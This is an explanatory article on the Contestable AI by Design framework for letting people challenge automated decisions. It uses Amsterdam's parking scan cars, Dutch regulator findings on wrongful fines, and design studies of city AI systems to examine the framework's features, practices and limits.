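# Contestable AI by Design: a framework for letting people challenge automated decisions

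## What contestability means and how the framework was made

Contestable AI by Design is a framework for building AI systems that the people they affect can challenge. It deals with automated decision-making, where software makes or informs decisions that matter to people. Kars Alfrink, Ianus Keller, Gerd Kortuem and Neelke Doorn, who all work at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, based the framework on earlier research and presented it in a 2022 article of the same name in the journal *Minds and Machines*. The framework has five features, which designers build into a system or its procedures, and six practices, which an organisation follows while it plans, builds and runs the system.

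A small example is a courier in Amsterdam who stops at the kerb to unload a parcel and later gets a parking fine in the post. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how the city enforces paid parking with camera cars. As an officer drives, software reads the number plates of parked cars and checks them against a national parking register. If nobody pays within five minutes of the scan, a parking inspector reviews four photographs. The inspector checks that the software read the plate correctly and looks for a reason not to fine the owner, such as unloading or waiting at a traffic light. An inspector who is unsure sends someone on a scooter to look. Otherwise the data go to the municipal tax authorities, who send the owner a fine. The courier has six weeks to appeal through a website that shows the photographs. An outside service will object on the courier's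 behalf, free of charge.

The field calls the courier a decision subject, meaning a person whom an AI system's decision significantly affects. The inspector is a human controller, someone on the side of the deploying organisation who uses, reviews or can override the system's output. The outside service is a third party. The courier's objection is called contestation. The cameras, software, inspectors and appeal rules form a sociotechnical system, since none of them produces the fine alone.

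Amsterdam added the human review and the website only after the cars were on the road, when it became clear that some circumstances might deserve an exemption, according to Alfrink's doctoral dissertation, *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Until then, the system had no good way to handle a case like the courier's. People who stop at the kerb every day, such as parcel deliverers and parents at a school gate, may have had this problem more often than other drivers.

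### Five earlier arguments

In *Designing Contestability* (2017), Tad Hirsch and colleagues argued for contestability because predictive models make mistakes and will go on making them. They wanted people to be able to step in before a machine's decision takes effect, since errors harm both decision subjects and the human controllers who answer for the system. Their example was software that evaluates how psychotherapists deliver therapy. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists the four remedies Hirsch's team proposed: testing the model to make it more accurate; making it legible, with explanations, confidence scores and a way to trace each output; training the users; and monitoring continually for systemic faults. The therapist both uses the software and is assessed by it, whereas with a parking fine the inspector uses the software and the courier receives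 the fine. A better screen for the inspector may catch more errors, but it doesn't give the courier a way to contest the fine.

In *Contestability in Algorithmic Systems*, Kluttz, Vaccaro and colleagues (2019) added reasons that apply even to accurate software. They argued that designing for contestation can reveal the values embedded in a system, fit the system to the setting where people use it, and build legitimacy among decision subjects. Alfrink and colleagues connect this to procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is made as distinct from its result. They expect it to matter most for marginalised groups, since people who have a voice in a procedure tend to see it as fairer. Perceived fairness is less valuable than actual fairness, though, because an office could make people feel heard and still fine them wrongly. This argument therefore needs to be combined with the one about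 errors.

Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argued that the means of contesting decisions must be a requirement at each stage of a system's life, and called this "contestability by design". Data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. In Almada's view, however, it is unclear whether the right covers only decisions with no human involvement or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. People who have the right may also lack the information to use it, or may get a human reviewer who brings in new biases. Developers choose data and models long before the system makes its first decision, and people can dispute those choices too. As Lyons and colleagues summarise the proposal, a representative sample of stakeholders would join the design process, which should expose risks early and leave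 less to contest later; in Amsterdam, for example, a courier involved in the design might have mentioned unloading before the first fine was issued.

What it means to contest something is a legal question, and Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, looked to Roman law for the answer. In Roman law, *litis contestatio* was the moment when the parties called on witnesses and fixed the terms of their dispute for judgment. This put them in a "procedural relationship", in which evidence, argument and verdict all had to refer to the dispute as they had stated it. Sarra concludes that to contest is to make "an articulate act of defense", which is more than voicing an opinion or asking for human intervention. The decision subject must get a hearing, be able to bring evidence, and get a decision from someone equally distant from both sides.

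A "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks an automated process, can fall well short of contestation. That person can verify that the system worked as it should and confirm the result without ever communicating with the decision subject. Where a machine usually outperforms people, a reviewer who overrules it has to explain to the organisation why it failed this time, so Sarra expects reviewers in that position always to agree with it. Amsterdam's inspector, who looks at four photographs of a van, is a human in the loop and may well spot a mistake. But the courier can only give their side on appeal, and on Sarra's account even the appeal is contestation only if somebody answers the courier's arguments.

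### Explaining a decision and justifying it

To argue about a decision, people need the right kind of information about it. Henin and Le Métayer's *Beyond Explainability* (2021) distinguishes explanations from justifications. According to the camera-car paper by Alfrink and colleagues, an explanation is descriptive and stays within the system, covering how the output came about. A justification is normative and has to refer to something outside the system to show why the outcome is good.

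For the courier, the explanation might be that the software read this plate in this street and found neither a payment nor a permit. That is enough to catch a misread plate, but it does not help a courier who accepts those facts and argues that unloading should not lead to a fine. That dispute is about the parking rules and their exemptions, so the city has to cite a rule and explain why it applies. If people could judge the system only by its own workings, the system would in effect set the norm by which they judge it. Henin and Le Métayer also held that a system nobody can contest loses legitimacy.

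Later researchers have kept the distinction and developed it. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, write that contestation requires "transparency of rationale" as well as transparency about the system. In *Explainability and Justification of Automatic-Decision Making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) use French university admissions as their case and describe justifications as reasons that aim to make a decision acceptable. But reasons meant to win acceptance can also be used to quiet complaints, and a decision subject who can't reply to them has received a justification without being able to contest the decision.

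### The definition and how it changed

By 2021 contestability had several meanings. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions on a proposed Australian AI ethics framework, which included contestability among its eight principles. The companies, universities, public bodies and individuals who wrote them disagreed about what contestability is, though they largely agreed that it protects individuals and saw it as needing the same processes as a challenge to a human decision.

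In 2022, drawing clearly on Almada, Alfrink and colleagues defined contestable AI systems as "open and responsive to human intervention throughout their lifecycle", which includes design and development as well as the time after a decision. Sarra's procedural relationship appears in that article's summary of earlier arguments, but it entered the formal definition only in 2023, when the camera-car paper added that contestable AI must establish "a procedural relationship between decision subjects and human controllers". The next paper, *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024), refers to a "dialogical relationship with decision subjects".

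The additions make the definition harder to meet. An organisation whose staff can correct the software at any time arguably satisfies the first wording even if decision subjects never get to speak to those staff, but it fails the later two. "Procedural" emphasises the rules for handling a dispute and "dialogical" emphasises the conversation, both of which Sarra had asked for.

All three wordings draw on what political theorists call an agonistic view of conflict, which holds that disagreement between legitimate adversaries is lasting and can be useful, so nobody should try to remove it all through consensus. Alfrink and colleagues want disputes to lead to improvements in the system. They write that stakeholders need not agree on every design choice or decision, but must agree on the procedures for resolving disagreements. However, those procedures may be unable to settle a courier's complaint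 that the procedures themselves are unfair. Alfrink and colleagues also warn that designers could use the promise of later disputes to excuse negligence. They therefore say that anyone who runs such a procedure must also account for the decisions that led to the dispute, which means keeping the chain of decisions traceable.

### Between principles and finished designs

Designers need more than a definition to know what to build. Alfrink and colleagues cite earlier reviews of AI ethics that had already found this problem. Jobin and colleagues (2019) found eleven recurring values and principles in ethics guidelines, but the guidelines differed on how to interpret them, why they matter, what they apply to and how to implement them. Morley and colleagues (2019) looked for ways to put such principles into practice and found that the available methods were unevenly spread across the phases of development,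 with little variety where they did exist.

At the other extreme are finished designs like Amsterdam's appeal website, from which a designer working for a hospital could copy very little. "Contestable AI by Design" aims for something in between, using the term "generative intermediate-level design knowledge" from the design researcher Jonas Löwgren and colleagues. Such knowledge is more specific than theory and more general than any one product. It is generative because it provides a starting point for a solution with particular qualities but leaves the solution's form open. For instance, respect for autonomy is a principle. "Give people a channel for requesting human review" is intermediate, because it specifies what must exist and what it is for. A website with four photographs and a six-week deadline is one way to build that channel.

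### The review

To find out what belonged at this middle level, the authors searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for journal articles and conference papers from 2016 to 2021. A paper qualified if its title, abstract or keywords contained the word "design" or a form of it, a term for AI such as "machine learning" or "algorithm", and a term for contestation. They took the contestation terms, such as "contest", "controversy", "debate", "disagreement", "dispute" and "dissension", from a thesaurus entry.

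The researchers removed duplicates and screened titles and abstracts by hand, partly to exclude papers in which "contest" meant a competition. Then they read the full texts and kept the papers that discussed "actionable sociotechnical system properties" contributing to contestability, meaning things somebody could build or do. They next looked at the works those papers cited and the later works that cited them, assessed what they found, and repeated the step once with the new finds. This left 19 sources.

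The analysis used reflexive thematic analysis, a method in which researchers build themes from texts through their own close reading. Alfrink, who collected and analysed the data, marked passages describing "active ingredients" of contestability, grouped similar ones and labelled each group. The next step was to look for relationships among the labelled properties, mostly by drawing them, with existing diagrams as a base. This produced two diagrams. One connects the features to the people around a system, such as developers, human controllers and decision subjects. The other places the practices along the phases of a system's life, which come from an auditing framework by the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator. Finally, the result was checked against the marked passages and a full reading of the sources.

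The paper describes its procedure in enough detail for someone else to repeat the search, though another reader might well group the passages differently. Support for the individual elements is uneven. In the paper's table, 14 of the 19 sources support requests for human review and 13 support explanations, but only two support built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour. All five works the paper uses to argue for contestability are also among the 19. Sources had to discuss something that contributes to contestability, so a study that tried a mechanism and found it useless could have been excluded. The review therefore shows what researchers recommend, but their agreement is poor evidence that the recommendations work.

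### What the authors say it cannot do

Alfrink and colleagues call their sample small and expect the framework to have gaps wherever the source papers do. Those papers come from particular fields, including law, computer science and the ethics of technology, and many are not based on empirically validated interventions. Most are also "context-free", written about automated decisions in general. Alfrink and colleagues did not test the framework in the article or explain how to use it in design, and they describe their diagrams as one step up from lists. A year later, in the camera-car paper, they wrote that the framework still had not been validated and lacked guidance and examples for practitioners.

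"Contestable AI by Design" also describes where its framework probably does not apply. The framework assumes that a decision significantly affects people, but that the stakes are less extreme than those of lethal autonomous weapons, and that a human has time to intervene. A courier can wait some weeks for an answer about a fine, but a driver who shares control of a car with software may have a fraction of a second to act. For such cases the paper refers readers to research on "meaningful human control", a separate field that concentrates on high stakes and short reaction times.

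The authors expect the framework to hold up "quite well" in local public services in OECD countries, where they did much of their empirical work. Public bodies there owe citizens a duty of care and answer to them, at least nominally, through democratic control. The parts of a system are often spread across public and private organisations. In Amsterdam, for example, the inspector who looks at the courier's photographs works for a company, while the city issues the fine.

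## The five features and six practices

Alfrink and colleagues draw the five features as links between an AI system and the people around it. Developers create built-in safeguards to constrain the system, and human controllers use interactive controls to correct or override its decisions. Decision subjects may also get interactive controls, as well as explanations, a way to request human intervention, and tools for scrutinising the system as a whole. Third parties use the scrutiny tools and can request intervention on other people's behalf. A courier with a parking fine could use four of the five features if the city had built them all.

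### Safeguards, controls and explanations

Built-in safeguards limit what the software can do by itself. One proposal is to run decisions through a second automated system that somebody outside the organisation controls. When the two systems disagree, the case goes to a human reviewer or to an automated procedure for settling disputes. The second system can run continually or only when a controller or decision subject asks for it, and its log gives outsiders a record of all decisions. Developers can also set formal constraints, which are rules the software cannot break. For this feature, the paper's table lists two of the 19 sources, and the text cites two more.

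An adversarial system of this kind helps only if it can detect something the first system misses. A second plate reader might catch a misread letter. But if both systems use the same parking register, both will show that the courier didn't pay, and neither will have any information about the parcel.

Interactive control draws on five sources and is mainly for human controllers. In its fullest form, the user and the software reach a decision through "negotiation". In simpler forms, the user can correct or override an output, or add local information that is missing from the data. Developers can use these corrections to train the software further, but if a user accepts nearly every suggestion, the new training data may treat the software's mistakes as correct.

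Explanations, a feature with 13 sources, must first tell a decision subject that a decision has been made, what led to it, and how to contest it. The organisation must be able to reconstruct each decision, so it has to store the inputs, the decision rules and the state of the model at the time. Alfrink and colleagues also want explanations to cover the organisation and the law around the software.

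When a model is too complex to describe, or its owner wants to keep the rules secret, people can still learn something from a "sandbox", where they change the inputs and see how the output changes. A courier might learn that the same van would not have been fined if it had a permit, but not whether the rule is fair. Explanations can also be too long to read, while shorter ones may leave out a detail someone needs to make an objection.

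### Asking a person to look again

Human review and intervention requests have the most support, from 14 of the 19 sources. They are meant to let a person use context and tacit knowledge to catch the system's mistakes. But a reviewer who has only the information the system used, or who lacks the authority to decide otherwise, adds little protection. A reviewer who answers an intervention request must also be able to change a decision the organisation has already made.

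The Dutch data protection authority set a similar condition in advice from October 2024, published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024). It held that intervention is meaningful only if the official knows how the automated process works and understands how it shapes the final decision. In November 2026 the authority found that the national tax office could not show meaningful human intervention in its use of algorithms, as Dagblad010 reported in *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026).

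Because a biased reviewer may do worse than the software, Alfrink and colleagues recommend comparing how the human and the fully automated procedure perform.

Anyone who appeals a decision has to notice the error, understand the rules and write an argument before the deadline. The paper calls for channels that are clear, affordable and efficient, with help built in. An appeal form could come with an explanation, in more than one format, of how the organisation makes its decisions, and with guidance on preparing a case. People could also speak to the decision-maker directly, or have a third party represent them. A representative takes over much of the work, but the decision subject still has to find out about the decision in time and pass the case on.

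Appeals usually deal with one decision each, which can hide a fault that affects many people. If 200 couriers got fines on the same street, 200 reviewers might each see an isolated mistake. Alfrink and colleagues want groups to be able to get explanations and act together, because people can suffer harm as members of a group. Publishing appeal cases would let decision subjects compare their treatment and find others in the same position, although a city would first have to remove identifying details.

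For Sarra, contestation also requires someone to answer the decision subject's arguments, so a procedure can offer all this and still fall short. Alfrink and colleagues also follow Sarra in holding that a machine can't meaningfully take part in such an exchange, though later research has reopened the question. The exchange must also be able to lead to a new decision, a reversal or compensation.

### Scrutiny beyond the single case

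Tools for scrutiny, a feature drawn from nine sources, are for people who want to question the system as a whole. Most of these tools are documents. A good set would let an outsider follow a goal, such as fining only drivers who owe money, through the requirements and specifications to the code. It would also cover the training data, the system's performance, the role of human decision-makers and the effects on groups.

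Developers can sometimes prove formally that software with explicit rules meets its specification, while machine learning requires statistical evidence. To protect its secrets, an organisation might use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof covers only the statement someone chose to prove. Documentation has a similar weakness, because the people who write it decide which risks to include.

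### Amsterdam's camera cars, feature by feature

The comparison below sets the framework against Amsterdam's parking enforcement as Alfrink and colleagues described it in 2023. They described it as background to a design study, so the city may have had features that they had no reason to mention.

| Feature | Status in 2023 | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Partial | Drivers have five minutes to pay after the plate scan, and no fine goes out without a human check. The description mentions no second, adversarial system. |
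| Interactive control | Present for inspectors | An inspector reviews four photographs and can drop the case or send someone to the street. Drivers have no such control. |
| Explanations | Partial | The appeal website shows the photographs. The description doesn't mention reasons for refusing an exemption. |
| Human review and intervention requests | Present, but exchange not documented | Drivers have six weeks to appeal online, and an outside service will object for them. |
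| Tools for scrutiny | Not documented | The city had a public algorithm register, but the description includes no error rates or system documentation. |

Amsterdam has since published more information for people to scrutinize. Its *Tax enforcement* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, last changed in July 2026, describes the process and lists a data protection impact assessment and an ethical guide. The city rates the system as low risk and names a misread number plate as the main danger. The entry has no figures on wrongful fines.

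National evidence suggests that misread plates are a smaller problem than missing context. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving*, a study based on a survey of nine municipalities that use scan cars. It found that the software generally reads plates accurately, but that still photographs often fail to show why a car is there. An officer on foot can see a courier carrying boxes from a van, but a reviewer looking at photographs may not. The reviewer may also miss the paper card that entitles a disabled person to park.

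The authority estimates that more than 10% of scan-car fines in the Netherlands are wrongful. Drivers overturn about 10% of fines by objecting, and other wrongly fined drivers presumably pay without objecting. On the municipalities' average figures, 1,000 scans lead to 11 fines, two objections and one successful objection. The authority assumes, for illustration, that one more wrongful fine per 1,000 scans goes unchallenged. It calculates that about 15% of fines would then be wrongful (two in 11 is nearer 18%, presumably because of rounding). That is only 0.2% of scans, so a city that looks only at the rate per scan will think its system almost faultless.

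It is less certain whether the cars made things worse. The authority writes that its data are too incomplete to compare enforcement with and without scan cars, but it concludes that the cars are causing a sharp rise in the share of wrongful fines.

All nine municipalities used human review. Four relied entirely on remote review, three sent an officer when in doubt, and two always sent one. The authority warns of automation bias, the tendency to assume that the technology is right, and cites a report by the local broadcaster AT5 that reviewers check dozens of images a minute. Amsterdam's practice of sending an officer when in doubt is a better safeguard than remote review alone, but it works only if the reviewer has doubts after seeing the photographs.

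Explanations were poor. At the time of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens survey, none of the nine municipalities mentioned the scan car in the fine itself, and only one told recipients they could see the photographs if they objected. Contractors handled objections in six of the nine, and in some places a single company does everything from the first check to debt collection. The municipality remains legally responsible, but such a contractor is far from the judge Sarra had in mind, who is equally distant from both sides.

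People who do object often win. According to figures from the broadcaster NOS, cited in an undated article in the Dutch magazine Linda, Amsterdam upheld 66% of objections, Utrecht and Rotterdam 75%, and The Hague 37%. If those figures are right, reviewers have the authority to reverse a fine, and the check before the fine misses many wrongly issued fines. The figures don't show whether anybody answered the drivers' arguments.

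Five of the nine municipalities had a safeguard that the framework paper doesn't mention, a "circuit breaker" that stops fines from piling up. It sets a limit, such as one fine a day or three in two weeks. The limit is needed because the letters arrive days after the scans, so a driver can get several fines before learning of the first. One person received nine wrongful fines and a wheel clamp because the municipality hadn't properly recorded a new number plate, even though the person had reported it.

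### The practices across a system's life

The framework's second diagram places the six practices along the lifecycle of a system, with developers doing most of the work.

| Practice | Place in the lifecycle | Sources, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante safeguards | Business and use-case development | 11 |
| Agonistic development | Design, and procurement of training and test data | 6 |
| Quality assurance during development | Building and testing | 8 |
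| Quality assurance after deployment | Deployment and monitoring | 7 |
| Risk mitigation | All phases | 5 |
| Third-party oversight | All phases | 7 |

Ex-ante safeguards come before anyone writes code. The organisation tries to foresee the system's effects, formally assesses them if they could be serious, and reassesses them whenever it plans a change. It can also make explanations and human review a condition for accepting the finished system. This requires deciding what people may contest, who may contest it, who is accountable and what kind of review a challenge will receive. Alfrink and colleagues include certification here but have doubts about it, because schemes are typically voluntary and run for profit, and there is little evidence that seals increase decision subjects' trust.

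Not all of the nine municipalities could produce a data protection impact assessment, although this part of the work is compulsory. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, generally considers one necessary before a scan car goes into use, and it wants a new assessment for every new task. Rotterdam began a trial in September 2025 in which the cars also look for vehicles on the pavement, and Amsterdam's register entry now includes stopping on the pavement.

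Agonistic development gives decision subjects and their representatives a say in the choice of data and models. They might argue that the system should record a van with its doors open as a delivery in progress. Participants could serve directly, as on a jury, or elect a board, and any settlement remains provisional. A single consultation can easily become "participation theater". Developers also have more power than couriers, so the process needs methods for dealing with that imbalance.

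Quality assurance during development means testing the system against stakeholders' needs while there is still time and money to change it. Developers can run the model on contrasting datasets to look for bias, or try it in a "living lab", a real setting that may reveal effects office tests would miss. They also have to learn what human controllers need in order to intervene. A trial on a few shopping streets might have shown that inspectors can learn little about unloading from a photograph.

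Once the system is in use, its operators should check that it does what its developers declared, watch for unfair results and misuse, and treat appeals as feedback. In the scan car case, the authority found that certain errors had recurred in the same form for several years despite repeated objections. Because objections can't reveal the full error rate, it advises municipalities to investigate a sample of unchallenged fines. Only one municipality reported having had both an internal and an external audit.

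Risk mitigation changes a system's surroundings, mainly by teaching users and decision subjects what the system can and can't do. A later poster by Alfrink and colleagues gives "environmental limits" as another example. Training could make inspectors more sceptical of the software, but it would not give them more information.

Third-party oversight gives regulators and civil society groups a continuing role. If a company has a legitimate reason to keep its model secret, a trusted outsider can inspect it in a secure environment. The authority's own study is a limited form of oversight because it was not a compliance investigation and does not name the participating municipalities. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), the authority also found that some councils do not properly check whether the companies doing the enforcement obey the law. A diagram centred on developers gives such councils little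 guidance. They buy the system from a contractor, who may hire further suppliers, so they have to write most of the practices into the contract.

### Agreeing only on how to disagree

All eleven elements are based on the claim that people need to agree only on procedures for resolving their disagreements. This idea is appealing in a city. A resident who wants fewer cars and a courier who needs kerb space may never agree on parking policy, but both could accept the same appeal body, much as political opponents accept an election.

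However, procedures can favour one side. Dutch municipalities may demand payment of a parking fine within 14 days, whereas drivers have eight weeks to pay a traffic fine. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens traces the shorter period to a 1990 tax-collection law that treats the fine as late collection of money the driver already owed. The deadline is therefore based on the assumption that the money was owed, which is what a courier who objects disputes. In January 2025, seven of the nine municipalities also required payment while an objection was pending, though a few have since stopped. The authority calculates that five fines in one day could in theory grow to about €1,000 within three weeks, including clamping and towing.

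It is unclear when drivers agreed to any of this or where they could dispute it. In April 2026 a member of the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, asked whether the government shared the concern that citizens often have to prove a fine wrong when the state made the error. In reply to parliamentary questions on scan-car fines, Minister Heerma said that municipalities are responsible for their own parking policy and that it would not be fitting to interfere, even where there are concerns (Gemeente.nu, *(Onterechte) parkeerboetes door scanauto’s zijn primair verantwoordelijkheid van gemeenten*, 2026).

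A defender of the claim could point out that people have recourse beyond the appeal website, because councils can change the rules and courts can hear cases. The Amsterdam court of appeal, for example, once ruled that the city's scan cars did not breach a European human rights provision. On this view, people have to accept only courts and elected councils, which is much more plausible. But we can infer little from that agreement about the appeal a courier actually faces, and a courier who lives outside Amsterdam cannot vote for its council.

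In the dissertation, Alfrink also judges a system by whether people could reasonably endorse it, given its reliability, the stakes, how far they are responsible for the facts it uses, and how its burdens fall on different groups. This standard covers results as well as procedure, so a system that gave every courier a fair hearing could still fail if couriers went on receiving far more wrongful fines than anyone else. People would need some agreement about how many wrongful fines are too many.

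The same gap weakens the authors' reply to the worry about negligence, which was a duty to account for the decisions behind a dispute. A traceable record could show who decided to review photographs from a desk, and when, but calling that decision negligent also requires a standard of care. The duty also begins with a dispute, so it doesn't cover wrongful fines that people pay without objecting. The reply is more convincing when an organisation has also followed the practices. If a city had set a maximum error rate before launch and sampled unchallenged fines afterwards, a council member could hold the designers to that rate without waiting for a courier to object.

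## What happened when the framework was tried in Amsterdam

Alfrink's dissertation combines the framework with studies of three public systems in Amsterdam: smart charging points for electric cars, camera cars, and a model for finding illegal holiday rentals. The charging study appeared in March 2022, a few months before the framework, and led to the work that followed. Alfrink and colleagues then tried the framework in a short film about a camera car, and parts of it in design workshops about the rental model. The studies used prototypes, a film and sketches, so none involved a contestable system in daily use.

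### Information without control

Amsterdam's smart charging points give cars more power when solar energy is available and less when demand on the grid peaks. This kind of link between software and infrastructure is hard for drivers to see, and the organisations behind the scheme worried that drivers would reject it. They designed a screen listing the rules that set the charging speed. Alfrink and three colleagues tested it with nine drivers, using a full-size cardboard charging point with a tablet on top, placed beside real fast chargers.

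Many drivers thought the rules were settings they could change. For example, they saw that shared cars had priority and expected to be able to turn this off. One driver, on learning otherwise, asked, "If I have no influence on it, what should I do with it?" Others found the screen a burden when they only wanted to charge the car. Most didn't mind software setting the charging speed, but several objected to the priority for shared cars, which none of them drove.

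Most of the drivers said that if they disliked a decision, they would look for another charging point. People with a parking fine can't choose a different city to handle it. Alfrink and colleagues concluded that drivers needed a way to argue with the people who set the rules. Only nine drivers took part, and most were well educated. The researchers also didn't test a screen with working controls, which they thought might have reassured drivers or made them more anxious.

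### A film about a rubbish car

For the camera-car study, Alfrink and colleagues used the framework to write a film script and hired a filmmaker. Their method was speculative design, which presents an imagined product realistically enough for people to discuss its consequences. The film lasts 1 minute and 57 seconds and shows a car that photographs rubbish in the street so that the city knows where to send its trucks.

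People feel watched by the city's camera car and spend less time outside. The software mistakes other objects for rubbish, and the model becomes outdated, so rubbish piles up where no truck comes. Residents read an explanation, contact the city and discuss the problem with an official, and together they decide what to do. The city then labels the car with its purpose, removes personal data before transmission, has a person check the images, and updates the model regularly.

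Between May and September 2022 the researchers showed the film to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI, and interviewed them. They grouped the answers into 13 challenges under three themes: helping citizens take part, connecting AI to democratic control, and building the city's capacity to act responsibly. One civil servant said that the film assumes a very assertive citizen and an official who has time to listen and is committed to acting.

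Assertive citizens are a problem because of what the civil servants called reporting inequality. Wealthier neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often than disadvantaged ones, and get better service than officials consider fair. Amsterdam's real rubbish-detection pilot, which inspired the film, was partly an attempt to correct this, since a camera can find rubbish that nobody has reported. But if the city adjusts the software whenever somebody complains, residents who are good at complaining regain their advantage, and the service can become less fair even when their complaints are sincere and well argued.

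Some civil servants replied that a change prompted by one person is justified if it benefits most citizens. Many thought officials and developers should interpret and weigh complaints. That would protect people who never complain, but it would also give officials back some of the power that contestation is supposed to give to the people affected by decisions. Inviting residents to help design a system doesn't solve the problem, because the same people tend to turn up. The city sometimes pays participants or goes to festivals and community centres to find others.

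### Why a good complaint may change nothing

The city often fails to act on the complaints it receives. A resident with a parking problem tends to ask the district office, which passes the question to parking enforcement, which may have to send an officer to the street. City staff who review a system's output can report faults through software connected to the developers' tools, but citizens can't, and the city had no means of using citizens' feedback to retrain its models. Even an improvement that works in a pilot can take three to five years to reach daily operation.

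Procurement can delay a change further. Amsterdam may build a system itself, buy a service that includes one, or subsidise an outside organisation, usually a non-profit, to carry out a policy. Purchasing contracts typically last three years. If a complaint in the first year convinces the city that a supplier should disclose more about its software, the city may have to wait for the next tender to demand it. Purchasing managers sometimes see the contract as buying a service and neglect to set conditions for the technology. The city can negotiate room for later changes, but it has to do so before signing.

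Limited staff time restricts the kind of exchange that Sarra considers essential to contestation. The civil servants expected that face-to-face conversations would often take too much labour to hold in every case. One compared the likely backlog with that for freedom of information requests, where staff were two years behind. The legal department already calls people who have lodged an appeal to make them feel heard, look for another solution and offer them a chance to withdraw. Such a call could quickly clear up a misunderstanding, but it could also persuade someone to drop a good case.

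These interviews are fairly strong evidence of obstacles inside the city government, since the civil servants knew its departments and contracts and had little reason to exaggerate their own failings. They are weaker evidence of what citizens want, because the researchers interviewed no citizens. Ten of the 17 civil servants worked in innovation and research, mainly on pilots, and all 17 gave only their first impressions of the film. Alfrink and colleagues consider Amsterdam relatively advanced in digital policy, so other cities may have more basic problems to solve first.

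### The five-loop model

The researchers used the interviews to build a model of where people can contest public AI. It starts from representative democracy. Citizens elect a council, policy-makers set policy, developers turn the policy into software, and officials and software make decisions about citizens. Five loops let people challenge or correct this process.

In the first loop, a courier appeals against a parking fine. In the second, couriers take part in developing the system, perhaps by showing developers what unloading looks like in a photograph. In the third, they take part in making policy and can argue for a longer unloading period. The last two loops are for monitoring patterns across many appeals. If dozens of couriers appeal against fines on the same street, developers learn about it through one monitoring loop and policy-makers through the other.

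Complaints need both destinations because some are about the software and others are about the rules. Developers can correct a misread number plate, but if they also decided how long a courier may unload, they would be making parking policy without a mandate. Some civil servants described the reverse problem, in which a new council changes a policy but nobody routinely updates the software that applies it.

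The researchers suggest that a fully contestable public system needs all five loops. They found that Amsterdam focused on individual appeals and participation in development, and they wanted more attention to policy-making and monitoring. The model adds elected politicians, who are not included in the framework's diagram of features.

However, monitoring appeals can reproduce inequalities in who reports problems. Suppose two streets each have 100 wrongful fines, and drivers appeal against 50 of them on one street and 10 on the other. A monitor that counts appeals will rate the first street five times worse. To avoid this, the city would also have to check fines that nobody challenged, as the Dutch data protection authority later advised. The loops as drawn begin with appeals, so they don't include that check.

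### Ten designs for a rental model

In 2023 Alfrink and colleagues turned the features and loops into a large infographic for designers. They tested it in five workshops at Dutch design agencies, with 18 professional designers who had between one and 35 years of experience. After an introduction to contestability, the designers spent 33 to 55 minutes sketching ways to make an existing model more contestable, and produced ten concepts.

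The model was meant to help Amsterdam find homes that people were illegally renting to tourists. Someone, often a neighbour, would report an address, and the software would add other data about the property and its occupants. It would then estimate the probability of fraud with a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases through a series of simple tests learned from earlier reports that officials had investigated.

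A civil servant would see the report, the risk score and an explanation produced with SHAP, a technique for estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction. If the average score were 20% and a home scored 60%, SHAP would divide the 40-point difference among the inputs. To calculate the contribution of an input such as family composition, it estimates how the prediction changes when that input is added to different combinations of the others, then averages the changes.

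The civil servant would then decide whether to investigate. Officers would inspect the home, and an enforcement lawyer would decide whether there was a violation. Fines ranged from €8,700 to €21,750. The civil servant could see from SHAP that family composition had raised the score, but not whether it was right to use it at all. The occupant might not know about the report or the score, so an inspection could come as a surprise.

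Amsterdam never fully piloted the model. Alfrink and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic and to new legislation that required hosts to have a permit and registration number. The city could then look for illegal rentals by collecting data from rental websites, without waiting for reports.

The researchers recorded which parts of the infographic appeared in each concept. They counted a part as partially present when the designers referred to it only once or twice.

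| Part of the infographic | Fully present | Partially present | Total, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for human review | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Tools for scrutiny | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Explanations | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Interactive controls | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Participation in system development | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Participation in policy-making | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Monitoring did badly, although the infographic gave it its own section. The designers may have found it hard to sketch a process that runs across hundreds of cases, or they may have run out of time. The table doesn't include built-in safeguards and covers few of the framework's six practices, so the workshops tested only part of the framework.

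The designers also had ideas that weren't in the infographic. Five concepts dealt with unreliable reports, since a neighbour might report someone out of spite. One remedy was to consider how many people had reported the same home. Four concepts varied the penalty, to treat a host who made an honest mistake more leniently than a business, or to let officials weigh the host's circumstances. Four would notify people at important stages, such as when someone reported them.

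This variety is some evidence that the framework can be "generative", as its authors intended. Designers took the same request for human review and imagined a website, a personal dashboard or a desk where people could talk to an official. But the study had no comparison group. Designers who had read only the description of the rental model might also have drawn an appeal website, since that is a familiar idea in public services.

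The researchers state that they advocate contestability and had worked with some of the participants before. Alfrink gave the introduction, led the discussions and did most of the analysis. The counts therefore record what designers drew after an advocate had taught them about contestability. They aren't evidence that the infographic made the designs more contestable, let alone that the designs would have helped anyone accused of illegal renting.

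### Arena, Black Box and Sovereign

The infographic was also meant to convey a way of thinking that Alfrink and colleagues call the "Agonistic Arena". They describe it as a generative metaphor, a term from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals frame problems. Such a metaphor leads people to see one thing as another, which suggests both what is wrong and what to do about it. A designer who sees public AI as an arena will look for places where people can contest its decisions and add them where they are missing.

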